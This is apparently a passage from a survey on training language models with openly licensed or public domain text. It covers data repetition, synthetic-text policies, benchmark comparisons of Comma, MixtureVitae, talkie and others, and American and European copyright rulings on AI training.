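About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The effective-data formula cannot represent this, because it never values repeated text below zero. They found instead that repetition raises the loss, compared with the same amount of fresh text, by about

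0.02 × (R·N/U)^1.07

measured in bits per byte. A bigger model therefore pays more for the same repetition. With 78 passes over 460 billion tokens, the extra loss would be about 0.02 bits per byte for a model of seven billion parameters and 0.28 for one of 70 billion.

Under the loss formula fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues, going from one trillion fresh tokens to 36 trillion lowers the loss by only about 0.02 bits per byte. Even the smaller of these repetition penalties could therefore cancel the whole benefit of the longer run, including for a model of Comma's size. This extrapolates both formulas far beyond the experiments behind them, but it is a reason to treat 7.5 trillion as optimistic.

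A developer also can't make up for a small licensed corpus by training a much larger model. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text constant, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with two billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

Replaying one portion of the corpus several times before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats over the whole training run. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss, and predictable text lost its value faster than varied text. The last result supports Comma's light use of patents, whose wording is unusually repetitive.

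Small collections inside a large mixture can behave differently from a whole corpus. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that when developers repeat a specialised collection heavily during pretraining, the loss on such text first falls and then rises. Comma's textbooks are also repeated, but far too few times for this to be a likely problem.

Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps, might get more from the same corpus than models that predict one token at a time. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion models gain substantially more from each unique token.

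### Filling the gap with code

Code is the most plentiful kind of openly licensed text, so developers can also use it to make up for missing prose. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the prose with Python code. Scores on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the training text. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and making four passes over the result, which gives eight times as many training tokens with little or no loss of quality.

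Comma's mixture is only 13% code. Without its code, the cleaned Common Pile has about 395 billion tokens. An equal number of code tokens, at the same four bytes per token, would take up roughly 1.6 terabytes, about a third of the licensed code that Kandpal and colleagues had before cleaning. Using that much would mean including code that they discarded as low in quality or not educational. The experiment also used only Python, so other programming languages might be less useful as a substitute for prose.

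### Three policies on synthetic text

Developers can use language models to produce text that their licensed sources lack, such as conversations, worked solutions or prose in a smaller language. The content of a translation comes from an existing document, while most of the content of an essay written from a short prompt comes from what the model learned in training. The three projects below differ in how much content they let the model supply.

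Kandpal and colleagues exclude all text generated by language models from the Common Pile because the right to license it openly is unsettled. The dataset does include over a million video transcripts produced by Whisper, a speech recognition model, but their content comes from the people speaking.

For GPT-NL, van Oort and colleagues accept synthetic text only if they can trace its content to a lawful source. They allow translations and rewritten data, but exclude text that a model produces from a prompt about a topic, because nobody can tell where its facts came from. Two collections meet this standard:

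- The larger one, with 6.2 billion tokens, consists of English and Spanish video transcripts that the translation model MADLAD-400 turned into Dutch.
- The other, with 1.3 billion tokens, comes from facts in Wikidata. A script first turned each fact into a plain sentence, such as one stating that Willem-Alexander holds the title Prince of Orange. Microsoft's Phi-4 model then paraphrased the sentences to make them less repetitive.

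Van Oort and colleagues say this maintains a "clean data lineage". That claim is more convincing for Wikidata, which is under CC0, than for the transcripts. The videos come from YouTube Commons, the collection Biderman criticised for its high rate of false licences. If an uploader had no right to license a video, the Dutch translation of its transcript is not validly licensed either.

Nguyen and colleagues use synthetic text much more freely in MixtureVitae, because they found too little reasoning and conversation in openly licensed sources. Their corpus includes paraphrased web pages, instructions with answers, and worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. They require the text that prompts the generator to be in the public domain or under a permissive licence, and the generator to have a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0.

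When Nguyen and colleagues removed the instruction, reasoning and mathematics sections, a model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 47% to 3%. People wrote some of that material, so the drop does not measure the effect of synthetic text alone. But it suggests that repeating ordinary licensed prose would have been a poor substitute, since more passes over old books and patents would not add the missing worked solutions.

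### Whether generated text inherits the generator's provenance problem

Suppose a developer asks a model trained on unlicensed web pages to explain photosynthesis and publishes the explanation under CC BY. One view is that the explanation inherits the model's provenance problem. The model may have reproduced a memorised textbook passage, and the developer can't license rights that belong to the textbook's author. Publishing that passage under CC BY would be licence laundering, possibly without anyone noticing. Even if no sentence matches an existing text, the developer benefits from the work of authors who never agreed to its use, and cannot tell who they were.

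A permissive licence on the generator does not resolve this objection. It permits use of the model's weights but does not show what rights apply to the text the model was trained on. MixtureVitae's second condition therefore protects developers from a dispute with the model's owner, but does little to protect them from one with a writer whose work was in the training data.

The opposing view is that a document's provenance should depend on its content rather than on the training data of the model that generated it. Copyright protects an author's expression, not facts or ideas. If a generated explanation of photosynthesis copies nobody's wording, it contains no earlier work to license. A teacher who learned the subject from copyrighted textbooks can likewise write a new explanation and publish it under CC BY. This argument is strongest for translations and paraphrases of licensed sources,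 where the generator contributes mostly grammar and vocabulary.

GPT-NL's developers do not hold either view consistently. They exclude Wikipedia because a model might legally be an adaptation of its training text. By the same reasoning, Phi-4 might be an adaptation of the unlicensed text it learned from, in which case its MIT licence could not settle the rights in that text. Their restriction to traceable sources makes copied passages less likely but doesn't remove the inconsistency.

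Whether synthetic text is acceptable depends partly on what the developer wants from provenance. It can be acceptable if the aim is to avoid distributing copied text, and the developer can reduce the risk of copying by searching it for long passages that match known works. But a developer who wants to use only work whose authors gave permission can't use the output of a generator trained on unlicensed text, however original that output is.

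A generator trained only on openly licensed text, such as Comma, would satisfy both aims. Text from a weaker model would probably be less useful, though, and errors in the licences of the generator's training data would remain. Developers can also generate text without a language model. Nguyen and colleagues produced some of MixtureVitae's mathematics problems with scripts that fill in templates, so the provenance of that text is clear. Scripted text is monotonous, however, which is why GPT-NL's developers passed their scripted sentences through Phi-4.

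## How models trained on licensed text perform

For the same number of training tokens, openly licensed text produces models about as good as many unlicensed corpora do. Models trained on licensed text tend to do better on academic knowledge and code, and worse on everyday common sense. Using equal numbers of tokens is a fair way to compare the quality of two corpora, but it doesn't account for the main disadvantage of licensed text, which is that much less of it exists.

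### The Common Pile test

Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on each of several corpora. All the models had the same architecture and trained on 28 billion tokens, so any difference in scores should come mostly from the text. For the Common Pile, the team used the cleaned and weighted mixture it had made for Comma. The unlicensed corpora were FineWeb, the lightly filtered web corpus OSCAR, and the Pile, an older collection of 22 varied sources. The Open License Corpus in the table is an earlier, smaller collection that is mostly open but includes posts from Hacker News.

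ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU covers academic subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA it picks which of two ways of doing a practical task would work. Guessing gives about 25% on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, and about 50% on PIQA.

| Training text | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Published average | Average of the seven listed tests |
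|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Comma's data | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 | 38.0 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 34.2 |

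The last column is lower because the published averages don't match the seven scores listed with them. An eighth score of 50% to 53% would explain the difference in every row. That range is consistent with scores on Winogrande, a two-choice test that Kandpal and colleagues say they left out because Comma's data includes material from it. The ranking is the same either way.

Comma's data beat the other licensed corpora on every test. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because all the tests are in English and only about half of its text is. KL3M, which has the strictest licence rule and the narrowest range of sources, came last.

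Comma's data also produced the highest MMLU score and tied with FineWeb on ARC, probably because it contains so many research papers. But its lead over FineWeb on MMLU is only 0.4 points, and all the MMLU scores are close to what guessing would produce. The losses are much clearer, at 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that found HellaSwag scores depend most on text from personal blogs and tutorials and on text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks.

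The Pile includes plenty of unlicensed text, but models trained on it scored even lower on HellaSwag than those trained on Comma's data. This suggests that the subjects missing from a corpus affect scores more than its licences do. Both corpora draw heavily on specialised sources, while FineWeb and OSCAR consist of ordinary web pages. A licence rule lowers these scores indirectly, because few people openly license ordinary pages.

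About 0.5% of Comma's data is ready-made tasks, such as questions with answers, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Kandpal and colleagues therefore trained another model without them. The published average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0, still above the Pile's. Scores fell by 2.3 points on HellaSwag and 2.0 on PIQA, but rose by 1.2 on a test of common-sense questions. If removing so little text can change individual scores this much, a one-point difference between two corpora means little.

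The experiment was also too short to test whether the Common Pile is big enough. A run of 28 billion tokens is 2.8% of Comma's one-trillion-token mixture, so the model would have trained on about a sixth of the text in even the most heavily repeated sources. The result would probably have been similar if the Common Pile had been a tenth of its size.

### Comma against older models

The Comma models are a more realistic test, with seven billion parameters and one or two trillion training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with models of similar size that other developers had trained on the same number of unlicensed tokens. Two of the 11 benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, involve writing short programs, and a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. The last column below leaves out those two.

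| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | All 11 tests | Nine tests without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma-1T | 1 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 1 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| StableLM | 1 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
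| RPJ-INCITE | 1 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Comma-2T | 2 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma-1T has the highest average score of the models trained on one trillion tokens, but only because of its scores on the code tests. On the other nine tests, its average is about a point below Llama 1's and above only RPJ-INCITE's. The lead on code is weak evidence for licensed text in general, because openly licensed code is plentiful and developers who use unlicensed web pages can train on the same code.

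Kandpal and colleagues report that Comma-1T beat models with the same training budget on over half of the tests. This holds against the three models in their main comparison, but when StableLM and OpenLLaMA are included, Comma-1T comes first on five of the 11 tests.

Comma, released in 2025, also benefited from newer training methods than most of its rivals, which date from 2023. Its developers used their best sources for the last part of training, then averaged ten saved versions of the model to make the final one. The comparison matches the models on size and number of training tokens but not on these methods, so Comma's training text may be somewhat worse than the model's scores suggest.

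Comma-2T, trained on two trillion tokens, gave a similar result. It came second to DeepSeek LLM overall, and was about 1.5 points behind both DeepSeek LLM and Llama 2 when the code tests were excluded. Its score on the harder part of ARC was 45.8%, down from 52.8% for Comma-1T, while its score on the easier part rose by 3.4 points. There is no obvious reason for more training to have opposite effects on two sets of science questions, so some of the change is probably chance.

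### Why equal budgets hide the shortage

Qwen3 8B averages 71.3%, which is 16.6 points above Comma-1T and 17.9 above Llama 1. Both of those models were trained on one trillion tokens, and they trail by about the same margin even though only Comma was limited to licensed text. But Llama 1's developers could collect more web pages for their next model, while Comma's developers were already repeating their best sources.

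At one trillion training tokens, models trained on licensed text match those trained on text not filtered by licence, so licensed text is good enough to train on. There may still be too little of it for a run as long as Qwen3's, even with heavy repetition.

Kandpal and colleagues include Qwen3 only as a point of reference and say they cannot reliably compare models with such different budgets. Some of Qwen3's 16.6-point lead must also come from newer methods and synthetic text, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of the extra tokens alone.

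Scores on individual tests help show whether a model lacked text overall or lacked particular kinds of text. Llama 1 is within about a point of Qwen3 on both HellaSwag and PIQA, so one trillion tokens of ordinary web text were nearly enough for these tests. Comma-1T is 14 points behind Qwen3 on HellaSwag and seven behind on PIQA, and doubling its training recovered less than two points on each. Closing these gaps requires different text, such as the small blogs and hobby sites that Comma's developers never had time to check for licences.

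Comma scored higher than Llama 1 on MMLU and HumanEval, but far below Qwen3, which was trained on a much larger and newer corpus. Llama 1 scored 34.8% on MMLU and 19.9% on HumanEval, while Qwen3 scored 77.0% and 94.5%. An academic or a programmer would notice the gap between Comma and Qwen3 on these tests more than the one on HellaSwag.

### The models trained on Common Corpus

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus. They trained the first, which has 350 million parameters, on a filtered subset of about one trillion tokens. The second has 1.2 billion parameters, and they trained it with one pass over the full corpus and three over the subset, or about five trillion tokens. They chose multilingual tests, which suit the corpus better than the English ones Kandpal and colleagues used. MultiBLiMP tests grammar, XStoryCloze tests whether a model can pick the right ending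 to a story, and XCOPA tests whether it can pick the likely cause or effect of an event.

| Model | MultiBLiMP | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus 350M | 77.4 | 50.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 76.2 | 53.3 | 54.4 |
| XGLM 564M | 71.1 | 53.7 | 55.0 |
| BLOOM 560M | 68.3 | 53.2 | 54.1 |
| Common Corpus 1.2B | 79.7 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 79.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| XGLM 1.7B | 71.0 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
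| OLMo 1B | 69.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |

Langlais and colleagues conclude that their models perform comparably to others of their size. This is fair for grammar, where the smaller of their models even outscores XGLM 1.7B. On the other two tests, where guessing between two choices gives 50%, the larger Common Corpus model gets only 52.6% and 54.1%. Gemma 3 1B and XGLM 1.7B both do clearly better. Training on old books and official documents seems to produce good grammar but poor everyday reasoning, which fits the weak HellaSwag results from training on the Common Pile. But the models in the table had different training budgets and methods, so the corpus may not be the only cause.

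Langlais and colleagues themselves say that Common Corpus is "only large enough to train small models currently".

### MixtureVitae's lead in mathematics and code

In a longer controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for 300 billion tokens. MixtureVitae has only 211 billion tokens, so its model made about 1.4 passes through the data. Averaged over ten general tests, this model scored clearly higher than those trained on Comma's data and Common Corpus. By the end of training, it had roughly caught up with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM models, though the models trained on DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered web corpus from Nvidia, still had the highest averages.

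MixtureVitae led on MMLU until Nemotron-CC-HQ overtook it after about 260 billion tokens, while most of the other corpora stayed close to chance. On HellaSwag and PIQA, MixtureVitae did no better than Comma's data, and both datasets trailed the unlicensed corpora. A different team, Kandpal and colleagues, had found the same pattern in a run one-tenth as long.

The largest differences were in school mathematics (GSM8K) and code (HumanEval and MBPP). IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

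| Training text | Tokens | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 300 billion | 53% | 32% | 38% | 19% |
| Comma's data | 300 billion | 6% | 13% | 22% | 19% |
| Common Corpus | 300 billion | 2% | 5% | 5% | 13% |
| C4 | 300 billion | 2% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| DCLM | 300 billion | 2% | 1% | 1% | 13% |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 300 billion | 3% | 2% | 0% | 9% |
| SmolLM2's corpus | 11 trillion | 31% | 1% | 35% | 18% |

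SmolLM2 is a finished model of the same size from Hugging Face, trained in several stages on unlicensed text. MixtureVitae's model beat it on GSM8K after training on less than 3% as many tokens. The HumanEval comparison is less reliable because SmolLM2 solved only about 1% of the problems, and a model that solves 35% of MBPP should do better. The test setup may not have suited SmolLM2.

### Contamination checks

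High scores on public tests can mean that the test questions were in the training text. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues removed common words such as "the", then searched all 346 million documents in MixtureVitae for runs of 13 words from the tests. They flagged a document if it had at least three matches and the matches made up at least 0.1% of its runs. The search flagged about 342,000 documents for HumanEval, 304,000 for MBPP and 34,000 for MMLU, but only 230 for GSM8K. HumanEval and MBPP are coding tests, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute their matches to common programming exercises that appear in many GitHub repositories.

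They then removed every test problem with a match and scored the models again:

| Test | Problems before | Problems after | MixtureVitae before | MixtureVitae after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,235 | 53% | 54% |
| MBPP | 500 | 331 | 38% | 38% |
| IFEval | 541 | 429 | 19% | 23% |

A third of the MBPP problems had a match in the corpus, but removing those problems did not change the score. A new model trained without the three parts of the corpus that held 90% of the documents matching MMLU scored the same on that benchmark as the original. These checks make it unlikely that the model simply memorised the answers.

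A search for matching words can still miss reworded test problems, and MixtureVitae contains a lot of reworded and generated text. The corpus also deliberately includes GSM8K's training problems, which are separate from the test problems but similar in style. Training on them is legitimate, but it gives a model an advantage over one trained on web pages alone, so the 53% partly reflects preparation for this particular test.

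Nguyen and colleagues raise a related doubt, which they did not test, about the problems they generated from templates. They write that a model may learn to handle new numbers but fail if a problem about adding two students becomes one about adding three.

### How much of the lead comes from the licence policy

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens each to find out which parts of the corpus mattered. They trained one on the full corpus, one without the web text, and one without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics sections.

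| Training text | GSM8K | MBPP | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| Without web text | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Without instructions, reasoning and mathematics | 3% | 14% | 19% |

Without the instruction sections, the model did no better at mathematics than one trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC-HQ. Its MBPP score was also lower than the 22% scored by the model trained on Comma's data, though the Comma model had trained on three times as many tokens. Removing these sections also caused the largest drop in the average of the ten general tests. The instruction sections therefore account for nearly all of the lead in mathematics and much of the lead in code. Oddly, they did not improve the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

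Nguyen and colleagues argue that their results challenge the belief that capable models need indiscriminately scraped text. The results support this at a small scale, but they don't show that careful licensing improves a model, since anyone can add worked solutions to an unlicensed corpus. The obvious test would be to train models on DCLM with and without MixtureVitae's instruction sections. Without that experiment, the comparison is mostly between corpora with many worked solutions and corpora with few.

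They also suggest that permissively licensed human writing is not enough on its own to teach reasoning. In their results, however, models trained on unlicensed web corpora did just as badly at mathematics, so ordinary web text does not seem to teach a small model to solve these problems, whatever its licence.

Much of MixtureVitae's advantage over Comma's data depends on synthetic text that the Common Pile's stricter licence policy excludes.

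### Fine-tuning on licensed articles

These experiments all compare whole corpora that differ in many ways besides their licences. A more direct test is to remove the documents with unacceptable licences from one collection and measure the change. Li (2026) did this for fine-tuning in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*.

Li's model uses a report of a medical trial to predict whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. The training set had 2,657 articles from PubMed Central. A script checked each article's own licence statement and kept only articles that were under CC BY or CC0 or in the public domain. If parts of a statement disagreed, the script applied the most restrictive one. This left 1,431 articles, or 54%, with 5,279 of the original 10,046 questions.

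The model trained on all the articles answered 94.1% of the 1,218 test questions correctly. The same configuration trained only on the permissively licensed articles was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 2.1 points. It made about 15 more errors, an increase of about a fifth.

Li's comparison is weak evidence about licences, because the filter also removed almost half of the training examples. Li compared the filtered model with one trained on the full set, but not with one trained on 1,431 randomly chosen articles. If that model had also lost 1.2 points, the smaller number of examples would explain the whole drop. A smaller loss would mean that the licence filter had removed unusually useful articles or left a less representative set.

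Li's study is weaker still as evidence about pretraining. Li started from Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pretraining text is unpublished, and trained only a small number of added weights. The model had already learned English, and probably a good deal of medicine, before the licence filter had any effect. Its pretraining text may even have included the test articles or their answers, which have been public for years. A developer who applied the same licence rule to pretraining would need licensed text to supply all of that knowledge.

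The filter also did not cover all of the model's training data. Li started from a version already trained on research abstracts, and had not checked each abstract's licence.

The result is more useful to someone building a specialised tool. Li's released version was trained for this task on only permissively licensed articles and answered 92.7% of the questions correctly. Gemma 4 31B, a general model almost eight times as large with no training on the task, got 87.5%. Fine-tuning made more difference here than the licence filter did.

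### Licensed-only models in 2026

Several newer models use only open or public domain text in pretraining. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters whose main training stage used 156 billion tokens of the Common Pile. The paper reports that TinyComma was the best open model of its size on the chosen tests. It uses the term "permissively licensed" loosely to describe the text, since the Common Pile includes share-alike works. TinyComma is meant to work alongside a stronger model trained on riskier text and reduce the chance that the stronger model reproduces copyrighted passages.

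Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, the current limit of the public domain for published works in the United States (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has nearly twice as many parameters as Comma-1T but was trained on about a quarter as many tokens. Apertus is much larger, at 70 billion parameters. Its developers removed web pages whose owners had opted out, but did not require the rest to have an open licence.

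Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, with the same architecture and amount of computation, according to the project's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. This is one of the few controlled comparisons of models with more than a few billion parameters. Talkie did worse on average, but came close to the twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, the gap in knowledge shrank by about half.

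Scanning errors and a different mix of subjects may explain much of the remaining performance gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Better transcription could therefore make public domain books considerably more useful for training, without any change in copyright law.

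The talkie model's output also includes some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations, so some later text must have got past the filters. Levine and colleagues mention wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books as possible causes. They treat this as a problem for historical research, but it is also a copyright problem because a modern introduction may still be protected. The chat version is further from a pure public domain model because its training included conversations generated with Anthropic's Claude.

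Another historical model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained only on text up to 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well models predict text in bits per byte, where lower is better. On text from before each model's cutoff, TypewriterLM scored 1.24, talkie 1.14 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 0.86. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but Llama did better than talkie with fewer parameters.

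### The distance from today's leading models

Comma trails Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, by about 14 to 17 points. Today's leading models are far ahead of Qwen3 8B, so Comma trails them by even more. Simple tests such as HumanEval can no longer measure that gap properly, because Qwen3 8B solves 94.5% of HumanEval problems within ten attempts.

*Chronologic* (2026) compares talkie with recent models on how well they represent the past, a test that should suit talkie because it was trained entirely on old text. One part measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers from the period, and talkie's base model came first in every category. Some modern models did worse than chance on the longer answers because they assigned a higher probability to modern wording than to the original.

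The scores for knowledge were very different:

| Model | Knowledge score |
|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 20.3 |
| Talkie, chat version | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 |

Talkie was trained on text from the period the test covers, yet it scored slightly below Qwen2.5 7B, which has about half as many parameters. Its gap with Kimi K3 and Gemini also reflects differences in size, training methods and amount of text, so the licence rule cannot explain all of it. Comparing Talkie with its twin trained on FineWeb better isolates the effect of the text, and that gap was much smaller. But the twin, like the models compared with Comma, was limited to a training budget that the smaller corpus could match.

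## What each choice costs in law and money

Developers who train on text of uncertain provenance risk damages, court orders and the loss of their datasets, while those who seek permission pay for licences, scanning and staff time. The largest known bill so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers over how it obtained books, rather than over training on them.

### American rulings

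The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that training the Claude models on copyrighted books was fair use, as was buying and scanning printed books, but that downloading more than seven million copies from pirate websites to keep in a library was not. Anthropic settled before a trial on damages.

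A US judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, 91% of which authors or publishers had claimed. The judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

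American law on damages helps explain why a company would pay so much after winning on training. Courts can award $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total could be from about $360 million to $72 billion. These statutory damages are available only for works registered with the Copyright Office in time, which is one reason the settlement covered far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded. Few people register a blog post, so the financial risk in a web corpus probably comes mostly from the books, newspapers and song lyrics in it.

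A licence that turns out to be false does not excuse the copying. But if a developer had no reason to doubt it, an American court may reduce the minimum statutory damages to $200 a work. Checking licences can therefore reduce what a developer owes, even when the check fails to catch a false one.

Alsup's fair use ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. The settlement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Two days after Alsup ruled, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model's output could flood the market for the originals.

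*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. The opinions are in the public domain, but editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, add headnotes, short statements of points of law. A contractor used thousands of these headnotes to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos for Ross. The district court examined 2,830 headnotes and found that, for 2,243 of them, the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

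On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose. The ruling upholds a partial judgment, so it does not end the dispute, and Ross can still ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

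Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a form of words if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language. Unlike generative AI, Ross's tool wrote no text of its own, and it competed with the company whose work it had used. A general chatbot trained on billions of pages competes much less directly with the owner of any one page.

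Even read narrowly, the case matters to people who build licensed corpora. A copy of a public domain judgment can include an editor's protected summary, so a developer who is free to use the judgment may still need permission for other text on the page. The case also shows that rewriting protected text does not always avoid infringement. The contractor turned headnotes into questions, and most of the examined questions were still too close to the originals. A developer who paraphrases unlicensed text with a language model could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

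The US government took a position in the litigation against OpenAI in 2026, but the courts still have to decide the question. Ross had cited a Justice Department statement on AI to the Third Circuit in its own defence. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the court the statement did not support Ross. The court then ruled against Ross.

### European rulings

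GEMA, a German society that collects fees for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. It had found that ChatGPT would reproduce them, sometimes word for word, in answer to simple requests such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, describes how the court treated each stage:

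- Compiling the corpus falls under the European exception for text and data mining.
- Training does not fall under it where the model memorises the works. The lyrics were fixed in the model because a simple prompt could bring them out.
- The answers infringed copyright too, and OpenAI was responsible for them because users had not provoked them with elaborate prompts.

The court also refused to treat owners' publication of their work as consent, because training language models was not a use they should have expected. It ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the lyrics both in its answers and in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter on ChatGPT's output could keep the lyrics out of its answers. Removing nine songs from a trained model is much harder, and the surest method is to retrain it without them.

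The judgment was not final when Meese wrote, and she thought an appeal very likely. In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages to composers. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court applied American law to training in the United States and still found infringement. It held that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

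In the first generative AI case at the EU's highest court, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, accuses Google of training the Gemini models on its articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes how the judges should decide, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026). He considers the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained on these articles. He answers them anyway, but calls some of his views on such matters provisional. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally covers the training of language models.

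The Advocate General is less favourable to Google on the output of Gemini, which can retrieve news articles from the web while composing an answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out two considerations: whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, and whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that a reader no longer needs the original.

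Szpunar and the Munich court disagree about whether the exception covers training. The judges may not settle this, because Szpunar advises them to dismiss the training questions and rule only on the chatbot's answers. His opinion does not bind them, and they have not yet ruled.

| Case | Training | Acquisition | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Fair use | Piracy unlawful, buying and scanning lawful | Not at issue | Settled, with final approval in July 2026 |
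| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Not fair use by a direct competitor | Not at issue | Not at issue | Partial judgment upheld in September 2026 |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Unlawful where the model memorises lyrics | Compiling a corpus lawful | Unlawful | First instance, not final when issued |
| *Like Company v. Google* | Generally lawful, in the adviser's view | Evading a paywall counts against the provider | Can be unlawful | Opinion only, judgment pending |

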